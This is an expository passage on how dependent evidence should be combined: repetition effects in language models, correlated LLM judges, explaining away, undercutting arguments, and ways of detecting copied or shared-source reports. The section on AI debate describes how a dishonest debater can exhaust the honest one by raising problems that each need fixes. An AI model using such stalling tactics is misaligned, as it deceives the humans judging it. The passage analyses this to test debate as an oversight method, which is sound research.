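Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that most models largely ignore exact repetition. They gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a message from a software tool that reported a wrong answer, and repeated the message up to eight times. They then measured how far the messages shifted the model's log-odds towards the wrong answer and away from the right one. Their unit is the natural logarithm, so one unit is about 4.3 decibans. These are four of the nine:

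| Shift towards the wrong answer | 1 message | 2 messages | 4 messages | 8 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.0 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

If the models had counted each message as independent evidence, eight messages would have shifted them eight times as far as one. Even Gemma-4-E4B, the model most responsive to repetition, shifted only 27% further with eight messages than with one.

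Two *different* messages, such as one from the tool and one from the user, had more effect together than one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. When the two were equally strong, the second added between about 29% and 61% of the effect it would have had alone, depending on the model. This discount would be sensible if the user had got the answer from the tool, but if the two messages were independent, the models gave the second too little weight. A model that resists repetition may therefore also give too little weight to independent confirmation.

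These results seem to conflict with those of Metales and colleagues, but the experiments differed in several ways. The arithmetic messages visibly came from one tool, while the news reports had different outlets' names on them. This probably explains much of the difference for Llama 3.2, since copies from one outlet did not persuade it at all. It can't fully explain the difference for phi4, which accepted 62% of claims after three copies from one outlet but only 21% after a single report.

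The models also had different levels of confidence before any repetition. One message from the tool shifted every model by more than 60 decibans. By contrast, after one news report, phi4 answered "Unsure" for about two thirds of the claims when given that option. After three copies, it answered "True" for 96%. A small increase in log-odds can change many yes-or-no answers if the model is near the point of switching, so counting accepted claims can make repetition look more powerful than measuring log-odds would. The two studies have no model in common, so differences between models may also explain part of the difference between their results.

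### Taking out the copies

If a model ignores notes about shared sources, one can instead remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues simulated a language model that learns from a stream of news, with a second model judging which claims it should learn. When the judge received only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies, depending on which model was the judge. It also accepted up to 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports did much worse, letting in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

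Missed copies limit the benefit of removing duplicates. If the program catches each copy with probability 92%, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, so the sender can gain by making more copies.

To catch rewrites, Metales and colleagues checked how many of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a report were missing from an earlier one. This identified 91% of phi4's rewrites. They then tested the check on real articles into which they had inserted claims. Acting as a judge, phi4 accepted 67% of the lies spread through rewrites. Removing the copies reduced this to 14%, or to 34% if the rewrites included invented details. But the check recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It also did not protect against two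 outlets that agreed on a lie without copying each other.

### Dependence among judges

Judges can depend on one another too, even if the arguments they read are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this with five language models, each using two different prompts, which made ten judges. They chose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs where the right choice was known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206, so the formula gives an effective number of

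$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.206}\approx 3.5.$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation would make the panel worth at most about 4.9 independent judges. Ignoring this correlation can change the conclusion of an experiment. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between the two sets of answers 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation. In mathematics, though, the two tests almost always agreed.

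More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93% of pairs, compared with 60% for that of the ten weaker judges, counting ties as wrong. The effective number of judges measures how much their errors overlap, so a group with a high number can still be inaccurate.

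An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. In one test, the experimenters reversed the correct answers for up to 20% of pairs, all of them pairs on which judges easily swayed by answer order had supported the same response. This made the majority vote less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the judges looked more independent.

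Judges may also fail together just because a question is hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested whether pairs of models failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain. They estimated difficulty from how often the other models failed, and gave more weight to shared failures on easy questions, since two good models are unlikely to both miss the same easy question by chance. Among 18 models, they found significant dependence beyond difficulty. The test helps find models with common blind spots, but someone counting votes also has to allow for difficulty, as in the jury theorem with easy and hard problems.

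The effective number of judges is separate from the effective number of arguments. Suppose ten judges read the three tram reports, and all of them multiply 3 by 3 by 3. However carefully they read, they will all make the same error and arrive at 27 to 1, or 96%, because none of them has allowed for the projection the reports share. If the judges count as 3.5 and the reports as 1.26, it would be wrong to multiply these and claim 4.4 independent arguments, because extra judges reduce the risk of misreading the reports but add no evidence about the tram.

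## Explaining away

Two arguments can also depend on each other because they offer rival explanations of the same fact. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* retells Judea Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A call saying that the alarm has gone off makes a burglary much more likely. A radio report of an earthquake then makes a burglary less likely, because an earthquake can also set off the alarm. For someone who hadn't heard about the alarm, the earthquake would be no evidence about a burglary.

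This drop in support is called explaining away. It happens in common-effect diagrams, like the ones linking the rain to the sprinkler and one conspirator's departure to the other's. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) treats it as a special case of collider bias, where "collider" is another name for a common effect. Selection can produce the same pattern. In an example from *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), an art school admits only people who excel at painting or sculpture. The two skills may be unrelated in the general population, but among the school's students, a poor painter is probably a good sculptor.

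### The full pilot

Suppose the city ran trams on a short pilot route and they were full. For now, we set aside the consultants' reports and the household survey and start from even odds on H. We also treat real demand as equivalent to the line meeting its forecast. Pilot trams fill up with probability 0.9 if demand is real, the city waived the fares, or both, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The city waives fares on 20% of its pilots, regardless of demand.

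A full pilot then has probability 0.9 if H is true. If H is false, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. The likelihood ratio is 3.46, a weight of 5.4 decibans, and the probability of H rises to 78%. What happens next depends on the fares:

| What the judge knows | Likelihood ratio of the full pilot | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| The trams were full | 0.9/0.26 = 3.46 | 78% |
| The trams were full and the city waived the fares | 0.9/0.9 = 1 | 50% |
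| The trams were full and the city charged the usual fares | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 90% |

The 78% is a weighted average of the other two figures, 90% and 50%. The full pilot has raised the probability of a waiver from 20% to 31%, so the judge's estimate is 31% of the way from 90% to 50%.

By itself, the waiver has no weight. The city is equally likely to waive fares whether or not demand is real, so someone who knew about the waiver but not about the full trams would stay at 50%. For someone who knows about the full trams, the waiver has a weight of −5.4 decibans. A list that gives each argument one fixed number can't represent this. If the waiver's number is 0, a judge who knows about both stays at 78% instead of returning to 50%. If it is −5.4, a judge who knows only about the waiver ends at 22% instead of staying at 50%.

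The general version of the sum, which weighs each argument in light of the earlier ones, does work. The weights are +5.4 and −5.4 if the judge hears about the pilot first, and 0 and 0 if the judge hears about the waiver first, so the total is 0 in either order.

### When a second cause counts against the first

Finding a second cause doesn't always weaken the first. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, pointed out that confirming one cause can also make another more likely, and identified a property called product synergy that decides which happens. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, state the condition for two causes, A and B, that are independent beforehand. Once we have observed their effect, C, learning that B is present makes A less likely if

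$$P(C\mid A,B)\times P(C\mid \text{neither}) < P(C\mid A\text{ only})\times P(C\mid B\text{ only}).$$

Learning about B doesn't change the probability of A if the two sides are equal, and raises it if the left side is larger. For the pilot, the left side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The condition follows from Bayes' rule. Rearranging it gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid A,B)}{P(C\mid B\text{ only})} < \frac{P(C\mid A\text{ only})}{P(C\mid \text{neither})},$$

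which compares the likelihood ratio of the effect, as evidence for A, with and without B. A full pilot favours real demand by 1 to 1 if there was a waiver and by 9 to 1 if there wasn't. Here are all three cases, starting from even odds on A:

| How the causes combine | Effect with neither | With one | With both | A, given the effect and B | A, given the effect without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
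| Either is enough | 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Each triples the chance | 9% | 27% | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Both are needed | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In Henrion and Druzdzel's example of causes that support each other, smoke can come from a fire, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect an ignition source. Likewise, suppose the pilot trams fill up only if demand is real *and* the city has advertised the route. Learning that the city advertised would then strengthen the case for H. So pointing to another factor is an objection only if that factor could have filled the trams without real demand.

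The noisy-OR is a common model of competing causes, in which each cause has a separate chance of producing the effect. In a noisy-OR version of the pilot, real demand and a waiver together would fill the trams 99% of the time instead of 90%, and learning of the waiver would take the probability of H to 52% instead of 50%. If the trams were *not* full, the link would disappear, and the pilot would count 9 to 1 against H whether or not the city had waived the fares.

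Outside the noisy-OR, a third cause that nobody has checked can reverse the link. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give an example with these probabilities of the effect:

| | Third cause present | Third cause absent | Unknown (50% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Only one of them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

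A and B compete if we know whether the third cause is present. If we don't know, they support each other, because 0.99 × 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5. If B is absent, the third cause probably produced the effect, and it could have done so without A. The reversal is small here. If A starts at even odds, its probability is 66% when B is present and 63% when B is absent.

### Undercutting arguments and independent cons

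The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat a reason for believing something. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the belief. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts that reason, but it isn't evidence that the wall is some other colour, since red walls look red in red light too.

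The household survey is a rebutting argument, which makes it an independent con in the sum. It counts 4 to 1 against H whatever happened in the pilot. The waiver is an undercutting argument. To tell the two kinds apart, the judge can ask whether the fact would change the odds on H for someone who had never heard of the evidence it attacks.

A judge can get an undercutting argument wrong in two opposite ways. One is to leave the pro at full weight, perhaps because the waiver "says nothing about demand", which is true. The other is to stop counting the pro and then also enter the waiver in the list as a con. With the survey included, and assuming that it is independent of the pilot and the fares given the truth, the results are:

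| Treatment | Pilot | Waiver | Survey | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | −6.0 | 20% |
| Pro left at full weight | +5.4 | 0 | −6.0 | 46% |
| Pro removed and waiver counted as a con | 0 | −5.4 | −6.0 | 7% |

Entering +5.4 for the pilot and −5.4 for the waiver gives the right total, but this method can fail when there is another explanation for the full trams. Suppose there was also a bus strike during the pilot, which would have filled the trams just as well. If the judge enters that at −5.4 too, the three entries add up to −5.4, or 22%, although neither the waiver nor the strike is a reason to doubt that demand is real. Undercutting arguments like these can cancel the pro they attack but can't do more than that, however many there are, so it helps to attach each one to its target before adding anything up.

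Undercutting can also be partial. If a rumour had put the probability of a waiver at 50% before the judge heard about the trams, the full pilot would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and the probability of H would rise to 64%.

Some arguments both undercut and rebut. Suppose the city tends to waive fares where it expects few passengers, so the probability of a waiver is 10% if H is true and 30% if it is false. The waiver is then a con in its own right, worth 3 to 1 against H, and it also makes the full trams worthless as evidence. A judge who knows about both the waiver and the full trams should end at 25%. Giving the waiver its own negative weight is correct here, but that weight comes from the city's reasons for waiving fares. It would be the same if the trams had been empty or nobody had counted the passengers.

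### Undercutting the undercutter

An explanation that competes with H may itself have a competitor. Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold or be allergic to a cat. He then notices small paw-prints, which suggest a cat and make a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking in the next room. The dog explains the paw-prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again. Most people got the direction of each change right.

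In Henrion and Druzdzel's figures, the probability of a cold starts at 8%, rises to 52% with the sneezing, falls to 27% with the paw-prints and rises again to about 45% with the barking. The barking therefore adds about 3.5 decibans in favour of a cold, even though dogs have nothing to do with colds. A judge who had entered the paw-prints as a separate con would have no obvious reason to revise their weight on hearing a dog.

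A debater can use this pattern to waste an opponent's time. Kovařík and Carey built it into a question for AI debate by multiplying the true answer by a stalling function, S(x, y), where x is a possible problem and y is its fix. The function equals 0 if the problem is present (x = 1) and the fix is not (y ≠ 1). Otherwise it equals 1 and leaves the answer unchanged. Both features can take any value between 0 and 1, so each is extremely unlikely to be present, and the judge can ignore them at the start. But if a dishonest debater reveals that the problem is present, the judge's estimate falls to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that the fix is present too.

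Suppose instead that the problem and the fix each have a probability of 1%, and that the judge would otherwise believe the answer with a probability of 90%:

| What the debaters have revealed | Judge's belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| The problem | 0.9% |
| The fix | 90% |
| The problem and the fix | 90% |

The problem looks like an overwhelming con and the fix looks almost irrelevant, but together they leave the judge about where the debate began, except that the honest debater has one fewer turn left.

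Kovařík and Carey describe a stronger, less even version of this exchange, in which one problem needs several fixes and the honest debater must reveal them all. A question can also contain several problems. In a ten-round debate, an honest debater who needs six turns to prove the answer will run out of time if the opponent raises three problems that each need two fixes. And if the dishonest debater speaks last and saves a problem for the final turn, the judge will never hear the fix unless the honest debater has already spent a turn on it. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the speaking order changes the result much. If it does, the debate is probably far from reliable.

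### How much people explain away

People usually explain away too little. Fernbach and Rehder (2013), in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, taught 48 students about invented categories, such as a type of star in which high density and a very hot temperature can each cause a large number of planets. The students were told how strong each cause was and could look at a diagram of the causal links. They then rated how likely one cause was, given its effect. Their average rating was 14.9 when the other cause was absent and 12.8 when it was present, so they did explain away. But their ratings were no higher when they didn't know whether the other cause was present than when they knew it was. That is like giving the tram line the same chance after a pilot with unknown fares as after a free one.

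It's hard to say exactly how much people should explain away if they have only a verbal description of the causes. Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, therefore gave 51 students data from which they could work out the right answers, and paid them 8 cents for each correct one. The students looked at 32 imaginary people, one at a time, and saw whether each had high or low levels of three substances in the body. Two of the substances were causes of the third. Each cause was high in half the people and had a 50% chance of raising the third substance, which nothing else could raise. The students then estimated how many of 20 new people with a high level of the third substance would have a high level of the first:

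| Second cause | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 70% |
| Unknown | 71% | 59% |
| Low | 100% | 69% |

The students showed no explaining away. Of the 32 people, four had a high level of the third substance and a low level of the second cause. All four also had a high level of the first cause, but the students' average answer for such people was only 69%.

Rottman and Hastie repeated the experiment with 50 students and levels measured from 0 to 100. For each extra point on one cause, with the effect held fixed, students' estimates of the other cause should have fallen by 0.8 points, but they fell by only about 0.14 to 0.42. Explaining away may be easier with quantities because people can see that when the effect is an average of two causes and one cause is above it, the other must be below.

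Some failures may occur because the correct change is too small to notice. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, asked 37 people about a tropical disease that three types of mosquito can transmit. A patient has the disease, and a test shows that an infected mosquito of one type has bitten them. Participants judged whether a bite from another type was now more likely, less likely or just as likely as before. The correct answer is "less likely", but the probability falls by only about 4 percentage points. People chose that answer 35% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. When the test instead ruled out a bite from the first type, the probability of the other should have risen by about 16 points, and 66% of answers were correct. Small changes can't explain Rottman and Hastie's first result, though, because students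 missed a difference of 40 points.

### Language models on the same tasks

Several studies have given language models the questions that Rehder and Waldmann put to 48 students in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*. In one version, respondents read that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, with a sentence explaining each link. They then read some observations, such as high mobility and high urbanization, and rate how likely low interest in religion is on a scale from 0 to 100. The measure of explaining away is the rating when the other cause is absent minus the rating when it is present. For the tram pilot, the correct difference is 40 points. The students' average difference was about 9 or 10.

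This is much easier than judging a real list of pros and cons. The question includes both causes and the fact that each can produce the effect, with no other information. A judge assessing the tram line would first have to notice that an item about fares bears on an item about full trams. These experiments also have no advocate trying to hide such a connection.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro treated the presence of one cause as evidence for the other. Later that year, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more than the students. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 models and also found that most explained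 away more than people did.

The questions omit how common and how strong the causes are, so more explaining away isn't necessarily more accurate. If two causes are each present half the time, each produces the effect 90% of the time, and nothing else can produce it, the correct difference is 48 points. If each instead has a 50% chance of producing the effect, and other causes produce it 40% of the time anyway, the correct difference is only 9 points, about what the students gave. Dettki and colleagues found that most models treated the stated causes as close to sufficient, while people seemed to allow for unstated ones. For a tram pilot, where good weather or a local festival might also have filled the trams, the students' assumption could be better. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* includes explaining-away questions with stated probabilities, so those questions have correct answers.

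The 2026 study also tested whether the models were just recalling facts about cities and religion. It replaced the variable names with random strings of characters and added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. With the added sentences, many models explained away less, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained away strongly in every version.

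## Finding and grouping dependent arguments

A judge can correct for dependence only after finding out which arguments depend on each other. One way to record this is to sort the arguments into dependence groups. The arguments in a group share a cause, and the judge treats them as one unit. The three tram reports would form one group and the household survey another. The city knows this only because an official read the appendices.

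### Why the text is not enough

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defined a further report as redundant if it adds no information about the truth for someone who already has the earlier reports. In the notation of information theory, the condition is

$$I(\Theta; Z\mid R)=0,$$

where Θ is the truth, Z is the new report and R is the set of reports the judge has already admitted. The quantity *I*, called conditional mutual information, measures how much we can expect to learn about Θ from Z if we already know R. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many.

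A report can be redundant even if it has new wording, a new author and a new line of argument. Redundancy depends on what the judge already has, so if two reports are copies, either one is redundant once the judge has the other. Because the definition of redundancy is strict, a second consultant's reading of the census projection is dependent on the first but not quite redundant, since it adds a little protection against a misreading.

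Bara proved that a judge can't, in general, recognise redundancy from the content of the reports. The proof compares two cases in which the judge sees the same reports. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two reports support it, each right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of the claim is 70%. If its author investigated independently, the probability is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Any rule that uses only the reports' content must give the same answer in both cases. The best compromise is halfway between the two probabilities, which is wrong by about 7 percentage points either way. Knowing how reliable each report is doesn't help, because the figure is 70% in both cases.

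Text can still be a useful clue. If two reports contain the same unusual spelling mistake, one author probably copied the other. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) show in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that the groups can be recovered from text with certainty if and only if no two possible histories would produce the same texts but different groups.

### Many readings of one memo

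Bara tested what happens when a program ignores shared origins. A small language model read memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business, a second part as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure. The model had to work out the total. Each memo's figures added up to the company's true revenue plus a random error, so even a perfect reading would have been slightly wrong. A program then combined the model's estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

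With one reading of one memo, the range contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 readings of the same memo, this fell to 26.3%. The program had narrowed the range as if it had 32 separate memos, but rereading the one memo did not remove its error.

Bara then kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of memos. The range contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time with one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16. So the large number of readings was harmless as long as each came from a separate memo.

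A second program took into account which readings came from the same memo, and its ranges were right 85% to 94% of the time in the test with up to 32 readings. The model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its errors on the same memo, but the program treated these errors as random, so its ranges were still wrong too often. Accounting for this correlation as well raised the figure to between 94.0% and 95.3%. The judge therefore needs to know both where reports came from and whether their authors tend to make the same mistakes.

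### When wording misleads

A program can also try to find the groups by comparing the reports. The program Bara tested converts each report's explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups explanations whose embeddings are similar enough. For each of 200 companies, Bara separately varied whether four reports came from one memo or four memos, and whether their explanations were worded similarly or differently.

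Changing the wording changed the average number of groups the program found by 1.43. Changing the number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04, which could be due to chance.

The program made both possible grouping errors. A **false merge** puts arguments with separate origins in the same group, and a **false split** puts arguments with a common origin in different groups. When reports from four memos had similar wording, the program falsely merged 62% of the pairs. When reports from one memo had dissimilar wording, it falsely split 85% of the pairs. Making the program stricter or more lenient didn't help, because at every setting at least one error rate was about 85% or higher.

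The test was deliberately harsh. The explanations came from templates that didn't depend on the model's answer or reasoning, so their wording contained no information about which memo the model had read. The test shows that grouping by similarity can fail completely, but not how often real reports are this misleading.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar program on an easier task, using short texts they wrote about invented products. Some sets of four texts restated the same three facts from one marketing brief in different genres. Other sets drew on four separate sources: a laboratory, a user panel, an endurance test and service data. The program grouped the texts by their embeddings and got every set right. Two other programs, which looked for identical texts or shared runs of words, treated every text as separate, so they missed all the sets that came from one brief. Similarity of meaning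 worked here because texts with the same origin contained the same facts.

### Tracing sources

A more reliable method is to trace each argument back to the data or testimony behind it, by reading its references or asking its author. This can reveal that two very different texts share a source, or that two nearly identical ones have separate sources.

But separate sources don't guarantee independence given the truth. Bara points out that two datasets may sample the same population, two sensors may pick up the same interference, and two documents may share an unrecorded source. Even a complete list of the known sources can't rule out unknown ones.

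Authors may also hide their sources. If independent reports count for more, an author gains by not mentioning that a report relies on someone else's. Others have good reasons for secrecy, such as a journalist who wants to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography might let people prove this without revealing the sources, but how to reward honesty about sources is still an open problem.

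Language models make tracing harder because their training is also a source. A model asked only to reword a report may correct it or add to it from what it learned in training, so the new version may not be redundant. Two models that read different documents may also both repeat something from the same training data. Bara used invented companies so that the model could not already know their revenue.

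### Removing a premise

To find shared assumptions, a judge can list the premises of each argument, suppose that one of them is false, and see which arguments fail. Suppose the city has these four arguments about the tram:

| Argument | If the census projection is wrong | If the estimate of how many drivers will switch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ridership report | Fails | Fails |
| Study of school travel | Fails | Stands |
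| Traffic model | Stands | Fails |
| Household survey | Stands | Stands |

The ridership report shares one premise with the school study and another with the traffic model, but the school study and the traffic model share neither. Any way of sorting the three into separate groups therefore gets at least one relationship wrong. If all three are in one group, the school study and the traffic model are treated as dependent when they aren't. If those two are in different groups, the report is treated as independent of at least one of them, although it shares a premise with each. Liu and colleagues handle such cases by dividing a document into parts that each have one origin, or by defining a combined origin for it. Here the city could divide the report into a part about residents and a part about drivers, if the two can be assessed separately.

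A false premise often weakens an argument without defeating it. If the projection is wrong, a consultant who used it but also did some fieldwork still has the evidence from the fieldwork. It therefore helps to ask how much the argument would be worth without the premise, as well as whether it would fail.

Almost any two arguments share *some* premise, such as the rules of arithmetic, so the judge also has to ask whether the shared premise is doubtful enough to matter. A doubt small enough to ignore when two arguments rest on the premise may be too large to ignore when five do. In the earlier example, the studies shared an estimate of how many drivers would switch, and that estimate had an 80% chance of being sound. Suppose the chance is 99% instead. Two favourable studies are then worth 7.9 to 1, close to the plain sum of 8.5 to 1, but five are worth only 22 to 1, far below the plain sum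 of 213 to 1.

The premise test can find a shared assumption even when the arguments use different data, but only if someone has thought to list that assumption. It also misses causes of dependence other than shared premises, such as an advocate's decision to submit only the favourable studies.

### Predicting one argument from another

The judge can also apply the definition of independence directly. The judge supposes that the tram line will miss its forecast and estimates how likely the second report is to be favourable, first without knowing what the first report says and then knowing that it is favourable. The judge then makes the same two estimates supposing that the line will meet its forecast. If the two estimates differ in either case, the reports are dependent.

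These are the answers for consultants who only read the census projection:

| Supposing that the line will | Second report favourable | Second report favourable, given that the first was |
|---|---|---|
| Miss its forecast | 25% | 69% |
| Meet its forecast | 75% | 90% |

The second report would be worth 75/25, or 3 to 1, by itself, but after the first it is worth only 90/69, or about 1.3 to 1.

In principle, this test covers every kind of dependence, including an advocate's selection and the case where a claim can be false for several reasons.

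The answers are only as good as the judge's knowledge of how the arguments arose. Someone who has never heard of the projection would put 25% in both columns of the first row. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment showed that even complete knowledge may not be enough. The test therefore works best after the judge has traced the sources and listed the premises, which give the judge something specific to think about.

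### Checking settled cases

If the same sources have assessed many earlier cases, the judge can measure how dependent they are. For example, the city could compare the consultants' errors on tram lines that opened years ago, looking separately at lines that met their forecasts and lines that missed them. This can reveal dependence even if nobody knows its cause. Bara estimated the correlation of 0.72 this way from 100 companies that were not part of the main tests.

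The cases must be settled, because agreement alone can't show whether the sources are right. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, proved this for AI agents that all rely on the same internal picture of a case. The agents' answers depend only on that picture, so the pattern of agreement would be the same whether or not the picture was accurate. In one example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts then accept 120 of the 200. The recommendations alone are equally compatible with the experts accepting all 200 or none.

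Settled cases can also be a biased sample. A city that builds only the lines its consultants favour never finds out which of the rejected lines would have succeeded, so it can't tell whether the consultants wrongly reject the same ones. The same problem arises with papers that none of Chang and Zhang's reviewers recommended. Of the acceptable papers that the third reviewer passed over, the second recommended 36. The first recommended only 6 of those 36, missing five for every one found, but also found 30 that the second had missed. If the first reviewer did no better on the papers the second had missed than on those the second had found, there are at least 5 × 30, or 150, acceptable papers that nobody recommended. The three reviewers together would then have found 120 of at least 270 acceptable papers, or at most 44%.

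That calculation assumes the reviewers don't specialise in different kinds of paper. Without any such assumption, the only way to estimate how many of the other 800 papers are acceptable is to have experts read some of them. A random sample of 192 would be enough to estimate the number to within 50, with 95% confidence.

Measuring a small correlation takes many cases. With 100 settled cases, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, and a true correlation of that size would almost halve the value of ten arguments. A one-off argument, such as a new objection to the tram's route, has no record to check.

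### Grouping by meaning

When there are thousands of arguments, people often sort them by meaning. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) introduced one method, key point analysis, which reduces a large collection of arguments to a short list of key points and counts how many arguments match each one. For a proposal to ban homeschooling, 61 arguments matched the point that mainstream schools are essential for social skills, and 20 matched the point that parents are not qualified as teachers.

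These counts show how popular a reason is, not how strong it is. If 61 people merely state the same reason, the judge has one argument. Those who also describe children they have taught add further evidence, but the count doesn't distinguish their observations from repetition.

People don't always agree on which arguments make the same point. Bar-Haim and colleagues had up to eight people match each argument to key points that a professional debater had written. For 22.8% of the arguments, fewer than 60% of people chose any one answer, whether a key point or "none". One such argument was that homeschooling lets parents push fringe views on their children. Some people matched it to the point that homeschools can't be regulated and others to the point that parents aren't qualified.

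Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, found both grouping errors in a later dataset of this kind. Only 68% of the arguments matched to a key point shared its reasoning, which means many groups contained arguments that didn't belong together. And 48% of the key points could be removed without losing a distinct idea, so arguments for one idea were spread over several groups. When a language model produced the groups and key points, the figures were 86% and 5%. These are rough estimates, since the test covered only three topics and one person judged the reasoning on each.

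But even perfect grouping by meaning would miss some dependence. One of the topics was whether routine child vaccinations should be mandatory. The person checking for repetition merged several key points into "Child vaccination saves lives", but kept "Children should not suffer from preventable diseases" separate. The ideas are different, but both arguments fail if the vaccines don't work. A judge who grouped them by meaning would count them as two, while one who used the premise test would find the premise they share.

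### Measuring similarity in logic

Researchers in formal argumentation, which represents arguments in logic, have tried to measure similarity more precisely. *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments* (Amgoud and David, 2018) treats an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. One of its measures divides the number of premises that two arguments share by the total number of different premises. If one argument has three premises, another has four, and they share two, there are five different premises and the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. A user who weights premises and conclusions equally then averages this with the similarity of the conclusions. If the conclusions are different, their similarity is 0 and the overall similarity is 0.2.

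This is a numerical version of the premise test, but the result depends on how people write the premises down. If one argument has the premise "the projection is accurate" and another has "the projection is accurate and fares will stay low", the measure treats these as different premises and finds no overlap. Amgoud and David warn in *Similarity Measures based on Compiled Arguments* that measures of this kind can miss redundant information and so underestimate similarity. Premises that an argument doesn't need cause a related problem, because someone could add them to a copied argument to make it look new. In *Similarity Measures between Arguments Revisited*, Amgoud, David and Doder addressed this by removing unneeded premises before comparing arguments.

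David, Delobelle and Mailly (2026), in *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments*, break premises into smaller parts and use language models to recognise related words, such as "house" and "apartment". To apply this to ordinary text, they used ChatGPT to translate sentences into logic, but set the importance of each part by hand.

These measures also count similar conclusions as redundancy, which is a deeper problem. David and colleagues consider a claim that is true only if two statements, *q* and *r*, are both false. Two arguments reach *q* from different premises, and a third reaches *r*. In their view, the two arguments for *q* overlap, so the judge should reduce their combined effect on the claim.

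But suppose that each argument has a 50% chance of being sound, independently of the others, and that *q* and *r* are false unless a sound argument establishes them. The claim then has a 25% chance of surviving two arguments for *q*, since both must be unsound, and the same chance of surviving one argument for *q* and one for *r*. Discounting the two arguments for *q* would penalise independent confirmation. A judge should compare only the premises to find dependence, but Amgoud and David's 2018 measures require the conclusion to have some weight.

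### What grouping errors cost

Either grouping error could change the decision on the tram line. If the consultants only read the projection, a false split raises the final probability from about 50% to 87%. If their reports are independent, a false merge that counts all three as one lowers it from 87% to 43%. Merging everything that looks suspicious is therefore not cautious, because a false merge can reverse a decision just as a false split can. How much weight a correctly identified group should get is a separate question.

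Liu and colleagues measured the effects of both errors on four small language models. The models read evidence on both sides of yes-or-no questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to one side's answer. To create a false split, they presented 160 words from a single document as four records instead of one. This made that side's answer 10 to 33 percentage points more probable, depending on the model and question set. To create a false merge, they presented 160 words from four separate sources as one record instead of four, which made the answer 9 to 32 points less probable. The words and their order were the same in each comparison.

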